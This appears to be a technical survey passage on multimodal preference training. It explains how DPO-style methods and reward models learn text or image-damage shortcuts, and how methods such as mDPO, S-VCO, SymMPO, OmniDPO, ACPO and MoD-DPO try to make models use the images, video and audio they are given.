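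DPO may fail to correct an existing weakness. Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of original images with those of copies with the key evidence masked. The two sets overlapped before DPO and still largely overlapped after it.

### Reward models with the images removed

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller version of the image-removal test on reward models, which score responses instead of writing them. They replaced the output layer of InternVL2-8B with one that produces a single score, and trained a separate reward model on each of three preference datasets. VLFeedback contains responses labelled by GPT-4V, POVID pairs good answers with versions that have hallucinations inserted, and RLHF-V pairs a model's responses with versions in which people corrected its mistakes.

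Li and colleagues removed the images during training, testing or both. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly on new examples from its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

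The last row is the most informative because those models had images throughout training and still lost an average of only 2.8 points without them.

Raw accuracy can make a model seem less dependent on images than it is, because guessing would rank half the pairs correctly. To correct for this, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts chance accuracy from the accuracies with and without images, then divides the second by the first. On two visual benchmarks, models kept 83% and 85% of their raw accuracy without images, but only 27% and 66% of their above-chance accuracy. The correction changes little for the reward models in the last row, which keep 88%, 98% and 93% of their above-chance accuracy without images.

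The text-only rules did not transfer well. When Li and colleagues tested each normally trained model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID ranked 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

Dataset size does not explain the drop. Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, and accuracy on the other datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

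Such a rule can arise from POVID, where the inserted hallucinations often add descriptive details that the question did not ask for. A model can then learn to mark down unnecessary description without checking whether it is true. After small edits to the two responses in one example, the reward models with and without images both ranked them wrongly. Length is another possible cue, but text-only accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.

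They also divided the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The normal reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This suggests that both kinds of model rely on similar cues, but some of those pairs may be harder or mislabelled, so shortcuts may not account for the whole gap.

#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

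Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and multiply the normal model's loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss and $\mathcal{L}$ is the normal model's loss. If the text-only loss is 1.5 and the normal loss is 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.75. If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the normal loss is 0.3, the weight is 0.25.

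In their idealised analysis, the method gives a weight of 0.5 to pairs for which the image adds no information and a weight of 1 to pairs where only the image can show which response is better. It therefore reduces the influence of pairs that can be judged from text alone but does not remove it.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. Because the training pairs were the same, this is stronger evidence that text shortcuts caused much of the failure than the 39.5-point gap is.

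The difference also affected which answers the reward models selected. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet without any selection. When the normal reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the best of 64 answers to each question, the score fell to 39.9. With the reweighted version, the score was 44.5.

### From explicit to implicit rewards

DPO uses the same pairwise loss as Li and colleagues, but with an implicit reward, so in both cases a model can lower the loss by relying on a text cue that separates chosen from rejected responses.

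An implicit reward may be even more sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model scores a response using an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to capture meaning, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because token probabilities must sum to one.

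In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had reversed the preference for the new wordings.

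That experiment used only four chosen and four rejected responses, so its result is extreme. In larger tests, implicit reward models were again less reliable when the wording changed, but they matched or beat explicit ones when the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths or code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit rewards consistently did worse than explicit ones in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

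Both comparisons used text-only models. They make it likely that DPO is at least as prone to text shortcuts as the reward models that Li and colleagues tested, but testing this directly would require training DPO and reward models on the same multimodal pairs.

### A loss term in which only the image differs

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds an input pair to each response pair. The model has to give the chosen response a higher reward with the original image than with an altered one:

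$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, x)}\right)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is the rejected one, which they make by randomly cropping the original.

A text-only rule cannot satisfy this term. Suppose the reference model gives the response a probability of 0.20 with the original image and 0.10 with the crop. A model that ignores the image would give the response the same probability with either image, so with β at 0.1 the loss would be 0.728, higher than the 0.693 at the start of training. The loss falls only if the difference between the images affects the model's probabilities more than it affected the reference model's. However, the usual derivation of DPO does not apply to this term or to other losses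 on input pairs.

mDPO also includes an anchor, which encourages a positive reward for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \delta\right)$$

where δ is a threshold, normally 0. Ordinary DPO can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further. In the sky example, "blue" rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and "grey" fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The DPO loss would be the same if "blue" had fallen to 0.15 and "grey" to 0.025. The anchor distinguishes these outcomes, with a loss of 0.673 in the first case and 0.708 in the second.

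The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image term and the anchor. Wang and colleagues tested the parts on Bunny. The last column gives the percentage of responses on a separate test, Object HalBench, that mention absent objects.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses with absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
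| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image term helped more than the anchor, but using both raised the MMHalBench score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. The image term compares two probabilities, so the model can satisfy it by making the response less likely given the cropped image. This might also make the response less likely given the original image, which the anchor would counteract.

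The clearest improvement was on questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that is not in the picture. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. There are only about a dozen such questions, but the difference is large and the model has to check the image to answer them. Scores on questions about objects' attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

Some of the reduction in hallucinations may have come from shorter or more cautious descriptions. On AMBER, another hallucination test, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the images, down from 75.6%.

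The choice of rejected image mattered too. When it was an unrelated image, 40.7% of responses mentioned absent objects, compared with 27.0% when it was a crop. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated images are too easy to recognise, so the model learns little about details.

### Joint training on text and image preferences

*Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar signs that LLaVA-v1.5 neglects the image. After preference training on pairs that varied only the response, the model did only 9% worse on 100 heavily degraded images than on the originals. Its attention also fell mainly on the surroundings instead of the object in the question.

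Neither result is conclusive. A small gap could mean the model can answer many of the questions from general knowledge, and attention is only a rough guide to which parts of an image affect an answer.

MFPO uses almost the same loss as mDPO, with equally weighted text, image and anchor terms. Its main innovation is how it makes the rejected image. It selects important words from the text preference data, uses a segmentation model to find the matching regions of the image, and adds noise only to those regions. For the kettle photograph, it might obscure the kettle but leave the rest of the kitchen intact. Training also moves from pairs with fairly low model uncertainty to pairs with higher uncertainty.

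Jiang and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on response pairs from RLHF-V. Before training, 53.6% of its responses on Object HalBench mentioned objects that were not in the image. With the anchor in place, training with only the text term reduced this to 21.9%, training with only the image term reduced it to 24.4%, and training with both reduced it to 13.4%.

The text term was therefore useful, but a model could reduce this kind of hallucination with a text-only rule, such as mentioning fewer objects or only those that usually appear together. The further improvement from the image term is better evidence that the model used the picture.

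mDPO reached 29.3% when Jiang and colleagues trained it on the same RLHF-V data. Since the losses are so similar, the difference probably comes mostly from the rejected images and the order of training. MFPO's rate rose from 13.4% to 16.0% when it trained on all the pairs together, and to 21.7% when it added noise to the whole image.

### Why matching the responses' modality does not help

Matched-modality negatives would not solve this problem. Both responses are already text, so a bonus for text cancels in the loss, but the responses still differ in wording. In the kettle example, replacing the violin response with another text response would help only if the new response were as plausible as the preferred one without the photograph.

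In general, a model learns to use whatever separates the chosen examples from the rejected ones. In the bridge case, that is the modality of the evidence, and in POVID it is unnecessary description. To teach a model to use an image, the developer needs pairs in which only the image distinguishes the chosen example from the rejected one. The video retriever's shuffled negatives did this by keeping the title and changing only the frame.

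The rule also applies to the remedies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to recognise simple image damage within a few training steps and then go back to learning text preferences. In that case, it would not have learned to interpret intact images.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* introduces SymMPO, which uses two similar, undamaged images with the same prompt. Each image has its own good response, which becomes the rejected response for the other image. For example, "kettle" is the preferred response for a photograph of a kettle and the rejected one for a photograph of a saucepan.

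Suppose a model's only preference is a text-based one for "kettle", with a reward margin of $T$. Its total loss on the two comparisons is

$$-\log \sigma(T) - \log \sigma(-T)$$

This is lowest, at 1.386, when $T$ is 0. A margin of 1 in either direction raises it to 1.627, so these pairs push the model away from any text-only preference. The two responses in each comparison also share one image, so the partition functions cancel.

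Another term in SymMPO penalises any difference between the two reward margins. This also discourages text-only preferences, because they increase one margin and reduce the other. But SymMPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss on pairs of accurate and hallucinated responses, and a model could still learn text shortcuts from those pairs.

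## Corrupted images, video and audio as negatives

Input pairs use the same response with two different inputs, so the model cannot rely on the response's wording to tell them apart. But if the altered image, video or audio always shows signs of corruption, the model can learn to detect the corruption without checking whether the response fits the input.

Damaging the image in an input pair teaches the model to rely on images, because the damage can make the response less likely only if the image influences the model. Training that damages one modality may therefore lead a model to neglect the others. This is the opposite of the bridge case, where rejecting passages teaches a model to disfavour text.

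### Blurred, pixelated and edited images

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* calls its version of this training Image-DPO. A vision-language model writes instructions for image generators and editors, which make new pictures from existing photographs. The same model then writes questions and answers about those pictures. Image-DPO blurs the picture, pixelates it or edits its contents to produce the rejected input.

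The published loss resembles mDPO's image term but leaves out the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\rho(m) - \rho(m')]\big)$$

Here $m$ is the original image, $m'$ is the damaged one and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For each image, $\rho$ is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. Both ratios start at 1 and neither can fall below 0, so making the answer less likely with the damaged image can add at most $\alpha$ to the margin, whereas with logarithms it could add any amount.

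The main test is ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three images each. One image shows what most people would expect, and the other two show something unusual, such as a football shaped like a ring. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the 600 unusual images, with and without a misleading hint in the question.

| Training | With hint | Without hint | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.67 | 37.67 | 31.1 |
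| Text-DPO | 31.34 | 37.83 | – |
| Text-DPO on damaged images | 31 | 37.5 | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.17 | 39.33 | 32.3 |

Text-DPO uses questions and images obtained in the same way as Image-DPO's, but compares a good and a bad answer to the same image. The control in the third row corrupts those images as Image-DPO does, so the model is trained on corrupted images but not trained to prefer the originals. This control did no better than ordinary Text-DPO, which suggests that Image-DPO's gain came from comparing images rather than from the extra variety in them.

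The gain is small, however. With the hint, the Image-DPO model answered about 19 more of the 600 questions correctly than the control did. Cambrian-8B improved much more, from 8.67% to 20.83%, but before training it had failed in 62% of cases to follow instructions such as giving a one-word answer, so some of its improvement may have come from better formatting.

### Recognising damage instead of content

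*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objects that a cropped or noisy image has no definite relationship to the response. A model can reject such an image because it looks unrealistic, without checking the details the response mentions.

Suppose the response is "a kettle on a stove" and the rejected image is a blurred copy of the photograph. A model could learn to make any specific description ten times less likely when the image is blurred, and shift that probability to answers such as "the image is unclear". With a DPO-style image term and β at 0.1, the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.585. It would fall by the same amount if the photograph showed a saucepan, because the change in probability depends on the blur and not on whether the description matches the photograph.

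The two-weight model describes this shortcut if $d$ records damage instead of modality. Every pair then has $d = +1$, so no pair pushes $b$ down. The model should be somewhat cautious about blurred images, but once it can tell the two images apart by the damage, it learns little about kettles from the pair.

A developer could check for this by training a classifier to predict which images are negatives from single images, without the question or response. Accuracy near 100% would mean that the damage is enough to identify them, while 50% would be no better than guessing. Blurred and pixelated images would probably be easy to identify. Image-DPO's edited negatives might be harder, because many of its original images also come from generators and editors.

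ViLP's images are undamaged, so a model that had learned only to recognise damage should not have improved on the benchmark. Image-DPO's gain therefore suggests that the model also learned something about image content, though the shortcut of detecting damage may have limited how much it learned.

### Images that are right for their own text

Wu and colleagues propose S-VCO, in which each image is the correct match for one response and the wrong match for another. For example, an image editor might replace a kettle on a stove with a saucepan. The edited image is then wrong for "a kettle on a stove" but right for "a saucepan on a stove".

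S-VCO also compares each image with no image at all. Wu and colleagues include this comparison because of a test with 1,000 captions, in which a vision-language model found the captions most likely without an image and least likely with the matching one. If $u(y \mid m)$ is the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m, y) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_1 [u(y \mid m) - u(y \mid \varnothing)]\big)$$

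$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m', y) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_2 [u(y \mid \varnothing) - u(y \mid m')]\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no image. The attend term rewards the model for finding a response more likely with its matching image, and the reject term for finding it less likely with the contradictory one. Making responses more likely whenever there is any image would lower one term but raise the other.

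If $y'$ is the response that matches $m'$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m, y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m', y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m', y') + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m, y')$$

If the model makes both responses ten times less likely whenever it detects editing, and both β values are 0.1, the sum of the first two terms falls from 1.386 to 1.278, so a one-directional version of the loss would reward this shortcut. But the sum of all four terms rises from 2.773 to 2.786, because the model assigns too little probability to the saucepan response for the saucepan picture.

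The training set, MVC, has about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. Wu and colleagues mostly kept pairs that an encoder trained on images with text represents similarly but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represents differently. They used GPT-4o to turn the captions into questions and answers.

They tested variants on LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B. The average is the relative improvement over the untrained model across all benchmark measures.

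| Training | Average improvement (%) | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) | MMVP accuracy (%) | ScienceQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46 | 69.0 | 74.77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both sides | −1.96 | 46 | 67.7 | 74.77 |
| DPO on MVC | 4.70 | 38 | 71.3 | 73.80 |
| mDPO on MVC | 4.67 | 38 | 70.0 | 74.65 |
| S-VCO in one direction | 5.98 | 39 | 71.7 | 74.44 |
| S-VCO on unfiltered data | 6.83 | 35 | 71.3 | 73.87 |
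| Full S-VCO | 8.59 | 35 | 73.0 | 73.87 |

The full loss did better than the one-directional version, as the argument about shortcuts predicts. But the one-directional version also never trains on the second response, so it may have done worse partly because it had less to learn from. On MMHalBench, the difference is about four questions out of 96. The model's greater reliance on images may explain the slight drop on ScienceQA, where images add only about 4% to performance.

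The symmetry removes any advantage from recognising an edited image or an unusual response on its own, but the model could still match the two. If the edited images tend to have more unusual captions, the model could learn to pair unusual captions with artificial-looking images. MVC's position changes offer a partial check on this because they involve no synthetic images.

### Similar photographs and the missing partition functions

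SymMPO also gives each image its own response, and it compares two responses to the same image so that the partition functions cancel. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* derives how omitting these functions for ordinary input pairs affects the gradient. If $u$ is the usual margin and $c$ is the missing difference between the partition terms, the gradient should weight a pair by $\sigma(-(u + c))$ instead of $\sigma(-u)$.

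Because $c$ does not depend on the model parameters being trained, leaving it out changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction. With a margin of 0.11 and $c = -0.07$, the pair's weight should be 0.490 instead of 0.473, which is a minor error. If $c$ were 3, the correct weight would be only 0.043, and ordinary training would give the pair about eleven times that weight. The objection therefore matters most when the two images lead to very different partition functions.

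For its second image, SymMPO uses the photograph that CLIP rates most similar to the first, from a set of 21,400 image–prompt pairs. With the same training data, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated on 49.0% of MMHalBench questions after DPO, 50.0% after mDPO and 42.7% after SymMPO. Removing the symmetric comparison from SymMPO raised its rate to 50.0%. DPO did best on Object HalBench, where 12.9% of its responses mentioned absent objects, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. On this test, removing the symmetric comparison lowered SymMPO's rate slightly, to 18.1%.

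*Mitigating Hallucination* suggests that the captions used to create the training data lacked fine detail, which matters more for long descriptions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO used the same captions.

In another experiment, mDPO and SymMPO used the same kinds of second image. SymMPO did better with similar, cropped, noisy and synthetic images, and worse only with black ones, which have no meaningful response of their own. Its advantage therefore does not depend on better images. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the partition functions, though, because SymMPO also compares responses directly and adds a term that keeps the two margins similar.

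Noisy images were among the better choices in SymMPO. This fits the argument for symmetry, because noise no longer predicts rejection when each noisy image is also the correct image for its own response.

### Several varied images

A model trained with only one negative per example can learn too narrow a distinction, even if that negative is undamaged. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a green apple as the only negative. The model might learn to reject green but not a pear or the wrong background.

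Their method, MISP-DPO, compares the right image with three wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(-\log \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\beta u(y \mid m_i) - \beta u(y \mid m)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss for several negatives, with images in place of responses. With three negatives, it starts at ln 4, or 1.386. If only one of them is green, a model that learns to reject green can at best remove that image from the comparison, which lowers the loss to ln 3, or 1.099. To lower it further, the model has to detect what is wrong with the other two. If the green image were the only negative, rejecting green could bring the loss close to 0.

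MISP-DPO chooses its negative images from COCO, a large set of ordinary photographs. For each prompt, it uses CLIP to represent how each candidate differs from the right image. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using a few active features. The method prefers candidates with large or unusual differences, and picks three that differ from one another.

The table shows the average relative improvement over each untrained model on five benchmarks. All the trained versions except DPO include an image comparison.

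| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.13% | 3.85% | 13.12% |
| mDPO | 0.22% | −1.16% | 10.51% |
| Three random images | 22.23% | −0.36% | 8.57% |
| MISP-DPO | 30.09% | 5.35% | 19.89% |

Using three random images as negatives did worse than ordinary DPO on both Qwen models, so adding more negatives was not enough to improve results. The gap between random and selected images is good evidence that the choice of negatives matters. The comparison with mDPO is less informative because mDPO used β = 0.1 and MISP-DPO used β = 0.5.

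Li and colleagues also tried using the three most similar images as negatives. The 3B model then had a hallucination rate of 19.79% on MMHalBench, compared with 13.54% with MISP-DPO. SymMPO had good results with similar images, but it also trains on a response written for each one. MISP-DPO treats every selected image as wrong, even though a second photograph of a kettle on a stove may fit the response.

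Using real photographs as negatives avoids blur and editing marks, but the correct images come from a different dataset, so any visible difference between the two datasets could still act as a cue. MISP-DPO also leaves out the partition functions.

### Noise in the video or the soundtrack

Models that take both video and audio make it possible to compare the effects of damaging different modalities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIDPO*, add random noise to the video in some pairs and to the audio in others. With $v$ for the video and $a$ for the audio, the two terms are

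$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta [u(y \mid v, a) - u(y \mid v', a)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{audio}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta [u(y \mid v, a) - u(y \mid v, a')]\big)$$

where $v'$ and $a'$ are the noisy versions. OmniDPO adds both terms to the ordinary DPO loss with equal weight. For the ordinary loss, the chosen answer comes from a model that had the video and a description of its sound, while the rejected answer comes from the same model without the description. The dataset contains 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos.

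Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with each noise term alone and with the full method. AVHBench contains yes/no questions about the audio or the video when the other may be misleading. The CMM columns give hallucination resistance, the share of questions about absent objects or sounds to which the model correctly answers "no".

| Training | AVHBench, video questions | AVHBench, audio questions | CMM, vision and language | CMM, audio and language | CMM, all three |
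|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.6 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 90.5 |
| Noisy audio only | 80.9 | 76.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 93.5 |
| Noisy video only | 82.4 | 66.3 | 88.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Full OmniDPO | 84.4 | 77.5 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 94.5 |

Training with noisy video improved the model's answers about video but made it much more likely to report sounds that were not there. Its resistance to this error on CMM fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. Each CMM figure is based on about 200 questions, so the fall is about 30 questions, too many to dismiss as chance. Training with noisy audio did less harm, lowering resistance on vision questions by four points, and it improved video answers on AVHBench.

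Among these experiments, the comparison between the two one-sided versions comes closest to changing only the modality of the negatives in DPO-style training. Both versions use the same response and clean clip, but they differ in which stream carries the noise. The comparison provides good evidence that one-sided input pairs can harm another modality, but it does not test one-sided response pairs or candidate pairs.

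The full method avoided both losses. Some of the recovery may have come from the ordinary DPO pairs, which neither one-sided version included.

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to 81.18% of AVHBench's audio questions before OmniDPO and 67.42% after. Part of the improvement could therefore reflect a general reluctance to say "yes". But this reluctance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the model's accuracy at confirming things that were present also rose slightly on CMM, from 91.7% to 93.3%.

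Noise is easy to recognise, so a model could lower both loss terms just by detecting static. OmniDPO was also less effective than ordinary DPO when the picture suggested a sound that was absent. On CMM's questions about over-reliance on vision, Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination resistance was 56.5% before training, 66.0% after DPO and 63.5% after OmniDPO.

### Soundtracks from other videos

*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) argues that noise does not address this problem because a noisy soundtrack still broadly matches its video. If a video shows a dog barking, the noisy soundtrack still contains barking, and the model can still guess the sound from the picture.

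They found that vision influenced their base model more than audio did. Giving the model more video frames lowered its accuracy on AVHBench's audio questions from 76.8% to 74.0%, while adding audio raised its accuracy on the video questions from 61.5% to 77.2%.

Their method, ACPO, replaces the whole soundtrack with one from another clip. It then makes two kinds of pair:

- A sensitivity pair is an input pair. The response describes the sights and sounds of the original clip, and the model has to find it less likely with the new soundtrack.
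- An attribution pair is a response pair. The prompt asks what the model hears in the altered clip. The chosen response describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected one describes the picture.

If the clip shows a police car and its soundtrack has been replaced with rain, the chosen answer in an attribution pair describes the rain and the rejected answer describes the car. The rejected answers always come from the visual modality, to counter the model's existing preference for it.

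Baid and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA2 on 5,000 pairs. About 60% were ACPO's own, and the rest were OmniDPO's noise and text pairs. They updated only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model. The last two columns of the table below give resistance to hallucination on CMM when one stream is misleading.

| Training | AVHBench, audio questions | AVHBench, video questions | CMM, misleading video | CMM, misleading audio |
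|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 84.5 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 80.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 85.5 |
| ACPO | 79.9 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

ACPO made the model much harder to mislead with video and slightly easier to mislead with audio. Baid and colleagues expected some loss on audio, because a model that ignores sound cannot be misled by it. The gain on video outweighed this loss. Training on sensitivity pairs alone was less successful. It reduced accuracy on video questions below the untrained model's, which they interpret as overcorrection towards audio.

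The model also became better at describing sounds. CIDEr, which measures similarity to reference captions, rose from 13.1 to 30.6 on clips with swapped soundtracks. It also rose from 27.9 to 43.6 on original clips, so the model had not just learned to name sounds that do not fit the picture. The score for describing the video in original clips fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.6.

Supervised fine-tuning on captions for swapped clips left accuracy on audio questions at 74.0% and cut accuracy on video questions to 64.3%. This suggests ACPO needs its rejected examples, although the control did not include the noise and text pairs.

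A swapped soundtrack may obviously not belong to the video, even though it contains no static. Sensitivity pairs could then teach the model to give any description a low probability when sound and picture disagree, just as a retriever might learn to reject mismatched titles and frames. These pairs worked best when the new soundtrack was fairly similar to the scene, which makes the mismatch harder to notice.

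Attribution pairs worked best with dissimilar soundtracks. Both responses in each pair are based on the same altered clip, so the mismatch between sound and picture cannot distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. A larger mismatch also makes it harder to guess the sound from the picture.

### Relevant and irrelevant modalities

A question about a picture should not have a different answer because the soundtrack has changed. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, build this into the objective. For a question about video, they maximise

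$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{a'}) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{v'})$$

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers with intact inputs, and $\pi_{a'}$ and $\pi_{v'}$ are its distributions with damaged audio and damaged video. For questions about visual content, the invariance term penalises changes in the distribution caused by damaging the audio, and the sensitivity term rewards changes caused by damaging the video. For questions about sound, the invariance term applies to damaged video and the sensitivity term to damaged audio.

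The resulting loss compares two responses to the same clip. If $D$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, the margin is

$$M = \beta(D - D_{\text{ref}}) + \beta_{\text{inv}}(D - D_{a'}) - \beta_{\text{sens}}(D - D_{v'})$$

where the subscripts have the same meanings as above. The total coefficient on $D$ is $\beta + \beta_{\text{inv}} - \beta_{\text{sens}}$, which has to be positive. Chaubey and colleagues use 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, which gives 0.07.

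They treat the results from damaged inputs as constants during each update, so training never directly lowers an answer's probability for a damaged clip. The extra terms only change each pair's weight.

The loss gives more weight to pairs for which the model's preference already depends on the relevant modality. Suppose $D$ is 20 before training for a pair of long answers to a question about video. If that preference disappears without the video and remains without the audio, the margin is −1 and the pair's weight is 0.73. If it instead depends entirely on the audio, the margin is 0.4 and the weight is 0.40.

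The rejected answers also help. Each one draws on the wrong modality, such as naming a sound when the question is about the picture. Most clips combine audio and video from different files. When Chaubey and colleagues used irrelevant rejected answers instead, average accuracy on AVHBench fell from 80.42% to 77.91%.

The next table gives the same measures as the ACPO table, but for Qwen2.5-Omni. MoD-DPO++ adds a penalty for answers that are likely given the text alone.

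| Training | AVHBench, audio questions | AVHBench, video questions | CMM, misleading video | CMM, misleading audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.38 | 84.15 | 67.7 | 80.7 |
| DPO | 79.68 | 84.39 | 63.5 | 80.4 |
| OmniDPO | 80.77 | 85.34 | 69.9 | 81.3 |
| MoD-DPO | 82.48 | 87.66 | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 83.40 | 88.19 | 75.1 | 84.3 |

MoD-DPO improved performance in both modalities on these tests. In the ablation, the AVHBench average was 77.02% with only one of the two added terms, 76.04% with only the other, and 79.74% with both.

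Results from different papers are not directly comparable. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 67.6% on AVHBench's audio questions in Chen and colleagues' tests, but 77.38% in this paper's tests before any training. OmniDPO raised the score on those questions by almost ten points in Chen and colleagues' tests, but by only 3.4 points in this paper's.

Chaubey and colleagues also compared ways of damaging the inputs. Average accuracy on AVHBench was 77.03% with blank inputs, 79.93% with random noise, 79.03% with unrelated clips and 80.42% with heavy diffusion noise. Very light diffusion noise gave 72.72%, barely above the untrained model's 72.07%, probably because the damaged clip was almost the same as the original. Unrelated clips did nearly as well as noisy ones, although they contain no added noise. This is consistent with MoD-DPO not relying on signs of damage, since its gradient never passes through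 the damaged clips.

### Cues other than content

A classifier that sees only the inputs could show whether a dataset gives away its negatives. The designs would probably differ as follows:

| Method | Altered input | Likely cue without the response |
|---|---|---|
| Image-DPO | Blurred, pixelated or edited image | Blur, pixelation or editing marks |
| S-VCO | Edited image with its own response | None, because each image is right once and wrong once |
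| SymMPO | Similar photograph with its own response | None, because both responses in a comparison share an image |
| MISP-DPO | Three varied photographs | Differences between image collections |
| OmniDPO | Noisy video or audio | Noise |
| ACPO, sensitivity pairs | Soundtrack from another clip | Mismatch between sound and picture |
| MoD-DPO | Damaged video or audio | Damage, but the model does not train on it directly |

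ACPO's sensitivity pairs could use the same symmetry as S-VCO. Suppose the original clip shows a police car with a siren, and the altered clip has the same picture with the sound of rain. A second pair could use the response "a police car, with the sound of rain", with the altered clip as the chosen input and the original as the rejected one. Mismatched clips would then be chosen as often as rejected, and the model would have to use the audio to tell which response fits. ACPO already separates its captions into visual and audio parts, so a developer could assemble these responses from existing data.

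## Choosing negatives from the matching modality

A developer can avoid one-sided negatives by taking each negative from the same modality as its positive. Modality then does not indicate which item the model should prefer. These pairs do not create a new modality preference, but they leave in place any that the model already has.

### Building the pairs

In the bridge case, the developer would need an image archive as well as the text archive, and could then build the pairs in five steps:

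1. Label the modality of each chosen item. A photograph with a caption needs a label of its own, because it contains both modalities.
2. Search for wrong items of the same modality. If a passage answers the question about the opening year, search only passages. If a photograph answers a question about the colour of the railings, search only photographs.
3. Keep the wrong items that the current model scores highly. A passage about a neighbouring bridge teaches the model more than a passage about tax law.
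4. Remove items that may be right after all, such as a second passage that also gives the opening year.
5. Compare the chosen and rejected items for remaining differences in length, style and source.

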